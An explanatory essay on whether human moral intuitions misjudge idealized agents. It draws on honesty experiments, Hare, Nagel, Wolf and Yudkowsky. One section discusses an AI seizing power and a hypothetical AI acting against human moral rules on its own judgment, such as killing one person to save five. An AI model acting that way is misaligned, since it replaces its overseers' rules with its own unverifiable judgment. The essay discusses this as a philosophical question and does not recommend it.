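# Why human intuitions can fail when judging idealized moral agents

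## What it means to judge an idealized agent

People learn to judge conduct by living among other people, who favour their own side, forget their promises and misjudge the consequences of their actions. Philosophers have long asked readers to judge agents without these faults, such as saints, or decision-makers who know exactly what will follow from each choice. AI developers have added a new kind of case by writing rules of conduct for their systems that hardly any person keeps. Moral philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether judgments learned among ordinary people are still reliable for such unusual agents.

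Suppose a friend has written a poor novel and asks for the opinion of an agent that never tells white lies. The agent says, as kindly as it can, that some of the dialogue is good, but the plot doesn't hold together and the book isn't ready for a publisher. Many people would think less of an agent that couldn't just say "I loved it". Their reaction may be evidence that the agent did something wrong or has an unattractive character, or it may come from seldom meeting anyone who behaves like this and not knowing what to make of it.

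This rule exists in OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how the company's AI models should behave, which prohibits even the white lies people tell to make each other feel better. Developers and users can override the honesty rule, but only with explicit instructions. One example in the document resembles the case of the novel. A user shows the model a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern, and a reply that praises the poem without pointing this out counts as a violation.

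### How people rate kind lies

*Selective (dis)honesty* (Cantarero and Białek, 2025) tested a case much like the novel on 886 participants, with bad cooking in place of bad prose. In the set-up, as described in Nautilus' *When Liars Are Perceived as More Moral* (2026), two cooks, Kate and Amy, have each made a horrible dish. Kate uses criticism to improve, while Amy finds it demoralizing. Participants rated evaluators who gave false praise as more moral than evaluators who told the truth. But when choosing an evaluator for themselves, 70% picked the honest one. They also preferred honest evaluators for other people, though they leaned more towards the liar for someone who takes criticism badly.

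An older experiment, in Levine and Schweitzer's *Are liars ethical?* (2014), points the same way. Its 196 participants judged a player in a money game. A player who reported a number truthfully would most likely get $2 and leave a partner nothing, while one who lied would most likely get $1.75 and leave the partner $1. Participants gave the liars 5.03 out of 7 for moral character and the truth-tellers 4.30, even though they could see that the liars were less honest. But honesty in this game was also greedy, so the result bears only indirectly on the critic of the novel, who gains nothing by telling the truth.

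Whether the friend can use the criticism also makes a large difference. *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy* (Jensen, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports earlier work by Levine in which 66.7% of participants thought lying was the more moral choice when the truth would hurt and do no good. When the truth would hurt but also be useful, 89.1% favoured telling it. So the honest critic should get a fair amount of support while the novel is a draft, and much less once it is in print.

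### Bounded and idealized agents

Thinking less of the critic is a moral intuition, meaning a judgment, made without conscious reasoning, that something is right, wrong, admirable or suspect. Lacewing uses a similar definition from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who describes "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment", together with a feeling of liking or dislike. Questionnaires measure such intuitions only roughly, since participants have time to think before they answer.

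Nearly all the agents that people judge morally are bounded, meaning they have limited knowledge, time, attention and self-control, and interests that bias their reasoning. An idealized agent, real or imagined, follows its moral principles far more consistently, impartially or knowledgeably than people do. An agent can have one of these qualities without the others.

Consistency means applying the same principle in every case it covers, including when the agent is tired or the truth is awkward. Impartiality means giving no extra weight to oneself, one's friends or one's group. Much moral philosophy requires this. For example, *The Moral Psychology of Raceless Genderless Strangers* describes utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one with the best overall outcome, as impersonal. Knowledge means having the relevant facts, especially about what each option will cause. The philosopher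 R. M. Hare's "archangel", an imaginary being with no ignorance and no bias, is an extreme example of an idealized agent.

The critic of the novel is ideal only in its consistency. It might be badly wrong about how the friend will take the news, and nothing in the story shows that it cares about strangers as much as friends. If it also had full knowledge and impartial concern, its answer might change, because it would know whether the criticism would help, and it would sometimes lie if its principle was to do the most good. The question "What would an ideal agent do?" has no single answer here until we specify the kind of ideal and the principle.

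Jensen and colleagues tested consistency against knowledge in five main experiments and ten supplementary ones. Some communicators told the truth without finding out how it would affect the listener, while others checked the effects before deciding whether to be honest. Participants judged those who didn't check to be more ethical and trusted them more. This seems odd given that people approve of kind lies, but Jensen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. People regard harmful lies as much worse than harmful truths, and a speaker who checks the consequences may misjudge them or lie for personal convenience. On this explanation, participants were allowing for the limits of bounded agents. The preference for unconditional honesty weakened when it was certain that checking would not lead to a harmful lie.

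### Judging the act and judging the person

"Think less of it" could refer to an act judgment, about whether the agent did the right thing, or a person judgment, about the agent's character. Someone could think the critic answered correctly and still not want it as a friend. Levine and Schweitzer's experiment can't separate the two judgments because its five-item moral character scale combined ratings of the player with ratings of the player's decision.

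The main families of ethical theory emphasize different things. Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcomes are. Deontology holds that acts must respect certain rules and duties, so an act can be wrong even when it has the best outcome. Virtue ethics starts from character and studies what traits a good person has and what someone with those traits would do.

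Philosophers often test these theories on a pair of cases about a runaway tram, which grew out of a 1967 paper on abortion by Philippa Foot. In the switch case, the tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge to his death in the tram's path. Most people accept turning the switch and reject the push, although each act kills one person and saves five. A simple consequentialist sees no moral difference between the two. A deontologist can answer that the push uses a man's body as a tool, and a virtue ethicist might wonder about the character of anyone who was able to push him.

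Readers of the footbridge case must also accept a stipulation, or assumed fact, that the push will certainly stop the tram. No one on a real bridge could know that, so the person who pushes is already an idealized agent in what they know, whether or not the reader's intuition reflects this.

There is good evidence that people's judgments of an act can differ from their judgments of the person who performs it. *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier, 2015) reviews several experiments. In one, participants thought that throwing an injured man off a sinking lifeboat to save the other passengers was morally correct, but they suspected a passenger who did it of wanting to save himself and judged his character more harshly. In another, participants praised a hospital administrator's decision to buy equipment that would save many future patients instead of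 paying for one boy's costly operation. They thought worse of the administrator because he seemed to lack empathy, though they also rated him a better leader than an administrator who saved the boy. *Morality is Personal* (Landy and Uhlmann, 2018) reports that findings of this type replicate well.

Uhlmann and colleagues don't regard such splits as mistakes. On their account, people use acts as clues to character, and someone deciding whom to trust is right to consider what an act suggests about the person who did it. This defence depends on how reliable the clues are. In ordinary life, a man who can let a child die for the greater good may well have little empathy. The same inference may not hold for an agent with a very different makeup, and the experiments did not test whether it does.

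### What an intuition is calibrated to

A judgment is calibrated to a population of cases if people learned it from those cases and its verdicts on them are mostly correct. A calibrated judgment can still be wrong every time on some small group within that population.

Suppose that 1,000 agents live under a rule, 50 of them idealized and 950 ordinary. Every agent breaks the rule in 5% of cases. The idealized agents break it only when they are justified. The ordinary agents are justified in a fifth of their breaches, and in the rest they are lazy or selfish, or have misread the situation. If each agent faces 100 cases, the breaches add up as follows.

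| | Agents | Breaches | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized | 50 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 950 | 4,750 | 950 | 3,800 |
| All | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 3,800 |

Only 24% of the breaches are justified, so an observer who condemns every breach is right 76% of the time. But the same observer is wrong about every breach by an idealized agent. Experience does little to correct this, because these errors make up only 250 of 5,000 verdicts.

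The policy of condemning every breach gets worse as idealized agents become more common. If they make up a share *p* of the population, the justified share of breaches is *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.8*p*. Once more than 37.5% of the agents are idealized, over half of breaches are justified, so the policy is wrong more often than right.

The same figure applies to a single encounter. An observer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is idealized should judge a breach unjustified, since it has only a 28% chance of being justified. If wrongly excusing a breach is as bad as wrongly condemning one, the observer should excuse it only when the chance that the agent is idealized exceeds 37.5%. If wrongly excusing it is three times as bad, that threshold rises to about 69%. How suspicious observers should be thus depends on how well they can tell the two kinds of agent apart and how bad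 their mistakes are.

The example assumes that idealized agents are always justified, which we can't know in advance in real cases. But it does show that our intuitions' good record with ordinary people is weak evidence that they are reliable with unusual agents. Freiman reports in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* that the psychologist Joshua Greene gives similar advice, recommending that people trust their intuitions in everyday settings and reason more critically about unfamiliar or controversial questions. The case of the novel falls between these, because giving a friend an opinion is an everyday act and only the agent is unfamiliar.

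### Three rival answers

On one view, the honest critic has done nothing wrong, and people misjudge the critic by applying a habit of judgment to a case it doesn't fit. They have learned that someone who hurts a friend for the sake of a principle is often cold, showing off, or settling a score. They extend this suspicion to an agent with none of these motives, much as the observer in the example condemns the 50 along with the 950. If this view is correct, developers who train AI systems on human ratings risk building the error into them.

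Others hold that people who react this way are noticing a real value that the ideal leaves out. Friendship may require some tenderness that a strict rule of honesty doesn't allow. Levine and Schweitzer suggest that benevolence may matter more than honesty when the two conflict, but they are describing how people judge, which doesn't show that those judgments are correct. On this view, the agent follows its principle perfectly, but the principle is poor or at least incomplete, so following it more consistently would only make matters worse.

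The remaining answer is that the reaction is sensible caution. Its defenders can grant that an agent exactly as described would deserve no criticism. But outside a thought experiment, people see only what the agent does and have to guess at its character. An agent that is merely callous, or that has learned to look principled, could give the same verdict on the novel in the same kind words. Wariness is therefore a reasonable policy, even if it is unfair to some agents.

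Each of these answers implies a different response to more information. If the reaction is caution, it should fade as observers gain good reason to trust the agent. If it detects a real value, it should persist despite that trust, even after careful reflection on where it came from. If it is a misfire, it might be just as persistent in the moment, but people who understood its source would have reason to stop relying on it. A single reaction may also mix all three, in proportions that vary with the agent and the rule.

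## From 1978: the argument that moral intuitions are made for fallible people

R. M. Hare, a moral philosopher at Oxford, offered an explanation of why a habit that may lead people to misjudge idealized agents serves them well the rest of the time. He presented it in a 1978 lecture, *Moral Conflicts*, and developed it in the book *Moral Thinking* (1981). Hare argued that people need moral intuitions because they have little time, know little about the future and easily fool themselves, and that a being without these limits would not need them.

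### Two levels of moral thinking

Hare starts from a small dilemma. A father has promised his children a picnic on the river, but a lifelong friend turns up from Australia, free only that afternoon, and wants to see the Oxford colleges. The father decides to show the friend round but still feels he ought to keep his promise. Hare asks how a sensible person can think they ought to do two things when only one is possible.

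Hare answers that moral thinking has two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as keeping promises and not lying, which they learned as children and which come with strong feelings. These principles have to be simple enough to learn and general enough to cover many situations that are alike in some ways and different in others. Hare compares a person without such habits to a driver who must decide from scratch, at every moment, what to do with the wheel and the brake. The principles also protect people from their own bad reasoning. Someone in a difficult situation can easily conclude that a lie would do a lot of good and almost no harm to others, when an impartial look would show that the indirect harm is much greater.

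Hare argues that when two principles conflict, or when someone asks whether a principle is any good, more intuition can't settle the question, because the intuitions are what is in doubt. Settling it takes critical thinking. Roughly, the thinker describes the situation and the options in full but leaves out all names, so that the description fits any exactly similar case. The thinker then looks for a judgment to accept in all those cases, including the ones where he or she is the disappointed child or the friend from Australia. Hare believes that only the option that does best overall for everyone involved can pass this test. Critical thinking therefore gives the same verdicts as act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its overall outcome.

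People also need critical thinking to choose their simple principles. Hare holds that the best set is the one that brings people's actions closest to what they would do if they could always think critically. A principle can belong to that set even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

### The archangel and the prole

Hare imagines two extreme characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. In a new situation he sees everything relevant at once, including the consequences of each option, and works out what to do by critical thinking alone. The prole, whose name comes from George Orwell's *1984*, can't think critically, even with time to spare, and has to get his principles from other people. Everyone is a bit of both, to degrees that vary with the person and the occasion.

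Hare calls an act right if the archangel would choose it. Since people can't consult an archangel, it is rational for them to do what is most likely to be right, which usually means sticking to good principles. How often someone should depart from those principles depends on how far they can trust their own judgment. Hare warns that people who overrate themselves may end up as "fallen archangels".

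The honest critic of the friend's novel does not fit this picture well. An agent that never tells white lies is following a simple principle, and if it is an AI model, it got that principle from its developers. In that respect it is closer to the prole than to the archangel, who would tell a kind lie whenever that was best for everyone concerned. Hare's argument could still support the critic's rule, but only as a good principle for an agent that can't be relied on to judge exceptions.

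### Seat belts and the innocent man

Hare thinks we should judge a principle by how it works in the cases people actually meet. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to wear one. A belt might, for instance, hold an unconscious driver in a car that catches fire when the crash would otherwise have thrown the driver clear, but it would be silly to reject the rule by dwelling on such cases.

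Generalizing from the example, Hare says that the size of the effects matters as well as their frequency. If the belt prevents an average harm of *g* in 95% of collisions and adds an average harm of *h* in the other 5%, then wearing it reduces harm on average as long as 0.05*h* is less than 0.95*g*. So the rule is a good one unless the rare harm is more than 19 times as large as the usual benefit.

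A driver with the archangel's knowledge would know when a collision was going to cause a fire, and would unbuckle before it. A passenger would think this was mad, and would be right about almost any other driver who did it. Judging this driver by what is true of most drivers is the same mistake as condemning all 1,000 agents in the earlier example because most of their breaches are unjustified.

Hare uses the point to answer a common objection to utilitarianism. In the imagined case, a sheriff hangs an innocent man because this will have the best overall results, and he knows that nobody will ever find out. Most readers feel that the hanging is wrong, which opponents count against utilitarianism. Hare replies that we should expect people to feel this way whether or not the hanging is wrong. Their horror of killing the innocent is a sound guide in ordinary life, and it doesn't go away when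 a philosopher describes an extraordinary situation.

He says much the same about a case from Bernard Williams, a British critic of utilitarianism, in which a man can save nineteen prisoners from execution only by shooting another prisoner himself. Hare says we naturally have qualms about this because our parents rightly brought us up to condemn killing innocent people. But he points out that even Williams seemed willing to consider that shooting might be right. Hare thinks Williams had shown only that decent people would reach that conclusion "with the greatest repugnance".

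This is a good reply to anyone who treats the repugnance as a refutation. If people would feel it whether or not the shooting was wrong, it is weak evidence either way. But the reply doesn't show that the shooting was right. Hare needs another reason to think the archangel would approve, and his only one is his account of critical thinking.

### Why we think worse of people who feel no guilt

Hare didn't want people to get rid of these feelings. He discusses the film *The Cruel Sea*, in which the commander of a small warship has to decide whether to drop depth charges on an enemy submarine. The charges will kill shipwrecked men in the water, but if he doesn't drop them, the submarine will escape and sink more ships. He drops them and is in anguish, and Hare comments that "we should think worse of him if he did not" suffer.

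He applies the same standard to himself in another example, where he is smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage and has to lie to the border guards. He is certain that the lie is right, yet he feels guilty as he tells it, and he thinks he would be a morally worse man if he felt nothing. On this view, guilt is a sign that someone's upbringing has worked. A person who can lie or kill without guilt, even for an excellent reason, may well do it next time for a bad reason.

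Hare's argument seems to imply that we shouldn't think worse of an archangel for feeling no guilt, though Hare doesn't draw this conclusion himself. The archangel doesn't need trained feelings to keep him from lying or killing when he shouldn't, so their absence isn't evidence that he will act badly.

The inference applies to guilt, which Hare distinguishes from regret. In his example, regret is feeling that it is a pity the children missed their picnic, without thinking that one has wronged them. An archangel who has imagined himself in the place of the men in the water would presumably regret their deaths. If he seemed not to mind, an observer might reasonably doubt that he had considered their interests, or that he was an archangel.

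### Nagel's objections

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel reviewed *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books and accepted much of it. He agreed that bizarre cases like the sheriff's are poor arguments against utilitarianism, and that it is better for people to feel an overwhelming revulsion against torture than to weigh it case by case. His main complaint was that Hare had "smuggled a moral intuition into his analysis of moral language".

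Hare claimed that critical thinking relies only on the facts and the logic of words such as "ought". Nagel tests this claim on a political disagreement. A libertarian thinks it is wrong to tax him to support poor single mothers, and would still think so if he were one. A socialist wants to tax the rich, whoever they happen to be. Both are willing to apply their judgments to everyone, and neither is misusing "ought", but they still disagree. To settle this, Hare has to add up everyone's preferences and prescribe whatever satisfies them most. Nagel says this step depends on an intuition he finds in the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick: it is wrong to put a small benefit to oneself ahead of a larger one to somebody else. Nagel calls this intuition "perfectly respectable", but some people don't share it.

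If Nagel is right, the archangel's verdicts are no more reliable than the intuition about impartiality behind them, and he can't tell whether that intuition is correct just by knowing all the facts. A defender of Hare could answer that such an abstract principle is less likely to be a by-product of ordinary conditions than a horror of hanging is. That may be so, but the argument is then about which intuitions to trust, and Hare had hoped not to rely on intuitions at all.

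Nagel also doubts that critical thinking can explain away all the others. Hare would say that people feel repugnance at betraying someone who has trusted them because a fairly inflexible disposition against it is useful. Nagel accepts that the disposition may be useful but thinks "something else is going on". The trust itself may give you a reason to keep faith, whatever the overall results. If so, an archangel who betrayed a friend for a slightly better outcome would be doing wrong, and people who recoiled would be noticing something real. Both explanations predict the feeling, so the feeling alone can't show which is right. Nagel argues that people have little reason to call it an illusion unless they already believe that only impartial benefit can justify an act.

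Nagel's last objection is to how Hare picks the everyday principles. Hare allows for people's natural partiality towards themselves and those close to them, and says that if he were as saintly as Albert Schweitzer or Mother Teresa he might hold himself to much more exacting principles. Nagel replies that this lets natural partiality override the stricter demands of impartiality, so Hare is no longer a full utilitarian, though Nagel finds the result more plausible than the undiluted theory. Hare's allowance also limits what we can learn about idealized agents from the everyday principles. If a principle lets people favour their own families because they would refuse to live by anything stricter, we can't use it to judge an agent that wouldn't refuse.

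### From the perfect agent to us, and back again

One part of Hare's case doesn't depend on utilitarianism. What a perfect agent would do can differ from what an imperfect agent should do in the same situation, simply because they are different agents. Philosophers call overlooking this the conditional fallacy, a term that goes back to a 1978 paper by Robert Shope.

Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, explains the fallacy with an example that Gary Watson used in 1975 and Michael Smith in 1995. A squash player has just lost and is so angry that he can't shake hands with his opponent without hitting her. A perfectly rational version of him would be calm and would want to shake hands. If the actual player tried to do the same, he would hit her, so he should leave the court instead. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*,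 describes a similar problem with information. A fully informed person never wants to find anything out, but it would be absurd to conclude that ignorant people have no reason to go to the library.

A common fix is to ask what the perfect version of a person would advise the real one to do. The calm squash player, knowing about the temper, would tell his angry self not to shake hands. This works well enough for the squash and library examples, though Suikkanen argues that it doesn't help with every theory of this type.

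People who judge an idealized agent reason in the opposite direction. They start from a rule that is right for ordinary people and conclude that a perfect agent who breaks it is doing wrong. This inference can fail for the same reason. "Walk off without shaking hands" is a good rule for players with an uncontrollable temper, but a calm player who followed it would just be rude. Similarly, a doctor who prescribed a drug without asking the patient any questions would normally be negligent, but the questions would add nothing if the doctor already knew everything about the patient.

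Suikkanen gives an example of this reverse mistake involving charity. It concerns a proposal by Nicholas Southwood, who bases morality on the code that perfectly rational people would agree to live by. On one version of the proposal, they choose a code for flawed conditions like ours, and the same code then determines what is right in their own world. Most affluent people in our world give very little, so Suikkanen thinks the code would require each person who follows it to give a vast amount. Suppose relieving poverty costs $1 million and only 100 of 1,000 affluent people will give. Each of the 100 has to give $10,000. If all 1,000 were perfectly rational and followed the same rule, they would raise $10 million, ten times what is needed. The right amount for them is $1,000 each, but an observer from our world might think they were stingy to give that amount.

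### Professor Procrastinate

The best-known case of this type is about keeping commitments. Holly Smith introduced it in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used it in 1986. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019), a student asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If Procrastinate declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If Procrastinate agrees and then doesn't write them, the student will get no job. Procrastinate is able to write the comments but, after agreeing, would freely choose not to.

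Possibilists think Professor Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing the professor can do, while actualists think the professor ought to decline, because of what would actually happen after agreeing. Jackson and Pargetter were actualists. In a passage that appears in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they argued for judging options by "what agents would do were they to adopt them".

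In a further passage reproduced in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter also noticed that their view, actualism, has an odd implication. Procrastinate ought to say no, and also ought to say yes and then write, though nobody can do both. They deny that this refutes actualism. If Procrastinate did say yes and write, it would be false that saying yes leads to nothing, and the reason for saying no would disappear. So the duty to say no exists only because of the professor's own failing.

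A perfectly reliable professor doesn't have this failing, so actualists and possibilists would agree that this professor should say yes. People who have learned what to expect from ordinary professors might disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first-rate job is worth 10 to the student, a second-rate job 6 and no job 0. If the chance that a professor follows through is *q*, agreeing is worth 10*q* on average and declining is worth 6, so agreeing is better only when *q* is above 60%. In a department where busy professors follow through 30% of the time, agreeing is worth just 3, and students would be right to distrust a busy professor who says yes. They will distrust the reliable professor too, and if that professor gives in and declines, the student gets 6 instead of 10.

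These cases show that we have to check what a moral rule depends on, not that any particular rule stops applying to perfect agents. The reason for declining depends on the professor's unreliability, so a reliable professor would not have it. But if betrayal is wrong because of what we owe people who have trusted us, as Nagel suspects, the rule against it applies to an archangel as much as to anyone else.

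### Corrupted hardware

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, made an argument like Hare's, with AI systems in place of the archangel. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that evolution has shaped people to seek power in the sincere belief that they will use it for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". The fact that seizing power seems noble to someone is therefore poor evidence that it would help anyone else.

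The remedy is a rule that sounds paradoxical: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power even when that would benefit the tribe. Yudkowsky explains that the wording has to be this strong because, if the rule only covered cases where seizing power *seems* beneficial, people would answer that in their own case it really is.

Yudkowsky then turns to the footbridge case, with a train instead of a tram. He imagines telling the philosopher that a human being can't be as certain as the story requires, though in a society of AIs with no tendency to be corrupt it would be right to kill the one. He finds this reply a bit evasive, because life does sometimes force such choices on people. Any legal system, for instance, has to accept jailing some innocent people in order to catch the guilty. He still thinks "the end doesn't justify the means" is a good principle for humans, but he wouldn't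 endorse it for a society of AIs that make well-calibrated estimates, meaning that things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. If a well-designed AI could find no third option and judged it right to push, he wouldn't take that judgment as a warning sign.

He also describes minds with the opposite bias, which exaggerate the harm that their own gains do to others. Without the rule "the ends do not prohibit the means", they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. The rule a mind needs therefore depends on the mistakes it tends to make.

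Yudkowsky adds the caveat that a single AI among humans has to consider what people will learn from its example. Someone who sees it kill one person to save five may copy the killing without having the AI's good judgment. The AI would then have a reason to keep to human rules even if it didn't need them itself. This caveat applies to every AI system now in use, since they all work among humans. The society of AIs in the argument is still hypothetical, like the archangel.

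In the comments, one reader pointed out the resemblance to Hare, and several objections followed. Phil Goetz asked whether power corrupts people because of their peculiar evolutionary history, or because of general facts about competition that would also apply to rival AIs. If cheating pays, an AI could work that out in a millisecond. Goetz also thought that Yudkowsky put too much weight on human bias and too little on the unpredictability of outcomes, which would also be a problem for an unbiased agent.

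Another commenter observed that corrupted humans would be programming the AIs. Someone replied that programmers were unlikely to build in a taste for power deliberately, but might build in something vaguely like it by accident. This reply is less reassuring now than in 2008, because developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing and can pass on human tendencies without meaning to. A commenter also asked what an AI should do if it concluded, with good reason, that its own hardware was hostile. Presumably it should adopt strict rules, as Yudkowsky recommends for people.

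A commenter called Roko offered a different explanation of why people like strict rules. It is fairly easy to check whether someone lied, and often very hard to check whether they did what was best for everyone, so a rule against lying leaves less room for cheating. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't thought hard enough about this and that it was obvious in retrospect. Roko's explanation is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because it gives people a reason to hold an AI to simple rules even if its judgment is excellent. They can't verify that it is excellent, and a corrupt AI would defend itself in the same way.

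The objection closest to Nagel's is that people got their prohibitions from biological and cultural evolution, for many reasons, rather than by reflecting on their biases. So we can't work out what morality would be for a perfect agent by subtracting the bias. Many philosophers think the trolley cases just show that human morality isn't utilitarian. In their view, an AI that pushes the man acts wrongly even if it has no human biases.

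### Why no actual system is an archangel

Hare and Yudkowsky both contrast fallible humans with a being that has none of their limits. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue that every finite agent, human or artificial, has to economize on moral thinking. An agent can take more people and relationships into account, which they call breadth, or follow the consequences of an act further into the future, which they call depth. Both use computation, so when the amount of computation is fixed, more of one means less of the other.

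In their simplified model, an agent that keeps track of *b* people and connections over *H* steps must satisfy

α*b* + β*bH*^*p* ≤ *B*

where *B* is its budget, α is the cost of representing each item, β sets the cost of following an item forward, and *p* (at least 1) says how quickly that cost grows with the number of steps. As an illustration, set α, β and *p* to 1 and the budget to 100. An agent that tracks 10 items can look 9 steps ahead, and one that tracks 20 can look only 4 steps ahead. Doubling the budget lets the agent track 20 items for 9 steps, but there is still a limit.

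The archangel's counterpart in this model is an "unbounded moral agent", which represents everything that matters morally and reasons about it exhaustively. Kanwal and colleagues treat this agent as a hypothetical standard and define moral regret as how far a real agent's choice falls short of the ideal agent's.

Their worked example is a social network of five users: two extremists, two moderates and a connector, through whom extreme views reach the moderates. A moderator can punish only the extremists or the connector as well. Punishment reduces polarization immediately but causes resentment, which spreads through the network more slowly. The scores below measure how well the network does under each policy, and scores closer to zero are better.

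| Steps the moderator looks ahead | Punish extremists only | Punish extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks two steps ahead punishes the connector too, and ends up about 0.32 worse off in the long run than one that looks ten steps ahead. A lack of breadth can cause the same harm. A moderator that groups the connector with the extremists has to treat all three alike, so it can't choose the better policy however far ahead it looks. In both cases, the moderator has the right values and knows exactly how the network behaves.

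Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers for this example, so it shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are. They also assume there is a correct measure of welfare for the ideal agent to maximize. Strict moral rules then seem mainly to save effort by ruling out some options before the agent compares them. Nagel would object, as he did to Hare, because a duty not to betray a friend may be more than a shortcut.

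The basic point holds despite these doubts, because it assumes only that thinking takes time and resources. An AI system that can follow thousands of people at once may still miss a slow backlash, so it will need simplifying principles of its own, and people are mistaken to excuse its breaches on the ground that it must have foreseen everything. But its limits may differ from human ones. Kanwal and colleagues warn that training AI systems to imitate human moral judgments risks copying human constraints too, including ones the systems would not otherwise have had.

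## From 1982: Susan Wolf's moral saints and the replies

Hare said he might hold himself to stricter principles if he were as saintly as Albert Schweitzer or Mother Teresa. The American philosopher Susan Wolf questioned whether anyone should want to be that saintly. In *Moral Saints* (1982), she argued that moral perfection is not a particularly good thing for a human being to aim at. She wrote that if moral saints exist, she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were among them.

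### The Loving Saint and the Rational Saint

Wolf defines a moral saint as "a person whose every action is as morally good as possible". She adds that, on the common-sense view, such a person would live mainly for the welfare of others or of society. A person could live this way from either of two motives. The Loving Saint finds happiness in other people's happiness and gives things up gladly. The Rational Saint wants much the same things as everyone else, but gives them up out of duty and feels the loss.

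Wolf thinks the Loving Saint and the Rational Saint would seem much alike to anyone who met them. Both would be patient, considerate, even-tempered and very slow to think badly of anyone. She suspects that some readers of this list will already feel relieved that they don't know any saints.

The simplest problem is lack of time. Someone who spends all their time feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has none left for reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving their backhand. Nobody needs any one of these, but a life without anything like them seems "strangely barren" to Wolf.

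Other traits go "against the moral grain", so they would be a problem even for a saint with time to spare. Sarcastic humour requires some resignation about people's vices, while a saint ought to look for the best in people and try to improve things. Wolf therefore doubts that a saint could laugh at a Marx Brothers film in good conscience. Gourmet cooking is suspect because no one can show that making a duck pâté in pastry is the best use of the effort. People who make one have decided not to justify everything they do against the good they could have done instead, and a saint never makes that decision. A saint may still turn out to be good at golf, and a round may bring in a big donation, but he can't take up the game for its own sake.

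Wolf distinguishes moral saints from Olympic swimmers and concert pianists, who also miss a lot. A swimmer has many desires, and the desire to swim is the strongest. The desire to be as good as possible doesn't just compete with other desires, but determines which of them count. If the Loving Saint can give up a fishing trip or a hot fudge sundae without regret, Wolf suspects that he never really loved them and is blind to part of what the world offers. The Rational Saint does love them, so she suspects that he gives them up out of a morbid fear of damnation or self-hatred. To her, both saints seem to lack or deny "an identifiable, personal self".

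### One thought too many

Wolf then considers whether the main moral theories would produce a more appealing saint, and borrows a phrase from Bernard Williams's discussion of a case by Charles Fried. In the case, a man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. The philosopher Daniel Callcut explains that Fried wanted to show that saving the wife was fair. On this reasoning, no impartial reason favours either person, and the stranger's spouse could just as easily have been the rescuer, so the choice is no more unfair than a lottery.

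Williams thought this gave the man the wrong motive. In a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he says the wife might hope that her husband's only motivating thought would be that it was his wife. If the husband also needs the thought that "in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife", he has had one thought too many.

Defenders of impartial morality reply that the man doesn't have to think about permission, as long as he would not save his wife if doing so were wrong. Callcut accepts that this helps but thinks it is incomplete, and changes the case so that the man is the ship's captain and can save either his wife or a group of passengers. Saving her now looks wrong, yet it isn't obvious that a man who loved her deeply could leave her to drown, or that he should. Callcut finds it neither realistic nor attractive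 to suppose that love goes only as far as morality permits.

Wolf uses the phrase against a utilitarian saint who allows himself a few pleasures. He might grow roses, since his own enjoyment is part of the general happiness. But he values the roses as a contribution to that total, so he has to be ready to give them up when something else would add more, which a person who simply loves roses might refuse to do.

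Followers of Immanuel Kant, who base morality on duties that everyone could rationally accept, are a harder case because Kant can be read in two ways. If he sets no limit on how far people should help others and improve themselves, the Kantian saint is as single-minded as the utilitarian one. He too has an extra thought, in his case about respect for the moral law, and Wolf says one hardly hopes to find that thought behind a father's care for his son. If Kant asks only for obedience to a limited set of rules, a perfect Kantian has plenty of time for interests such as playing the oboe. But then doing more than the rules require would not be morally better, which Wolf finds perverse.

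Wolf returned to the drowning case in a later essay. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her collected papers, *The Variety of Values*, most philosophers agree that the husband shouldn't think about permissibility during the rescue but see no harm in his wondering about it afterwards. Wolf finds even that unappealing in a lover, though she calls this a personal ideal, not a moral one. The reviewer disagrees, because real lovers can be tired, selfish or frightened, and sometimes need morality to push them into doing what love asks. This is a good defence of the extra thought for bounded agents, but a lover who never failed in these ways wouldn't need the push.

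### An unattractive life and wrong conduct

None of this implies that saints do anything wrong. Wolf says that Katharine Hepburn or Jane Austen is as good a role model as Mother Teresa, but that it would be absurd to deny that Mother Teresa is the morally better person. She concludes that moral ideals need not be the best personal ideals, and that "a person may be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral".

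Wolf separates two ways of evaluating a life. From the moral point of view, each person is one among many who are equally real and equally deserving. From what she calls the point of view of individual perfection, we consider what kinds of people it would be good to be. They need not be the happiest or best off, since someone can have good reason to care about difficult music even if it doesn't benefit them.

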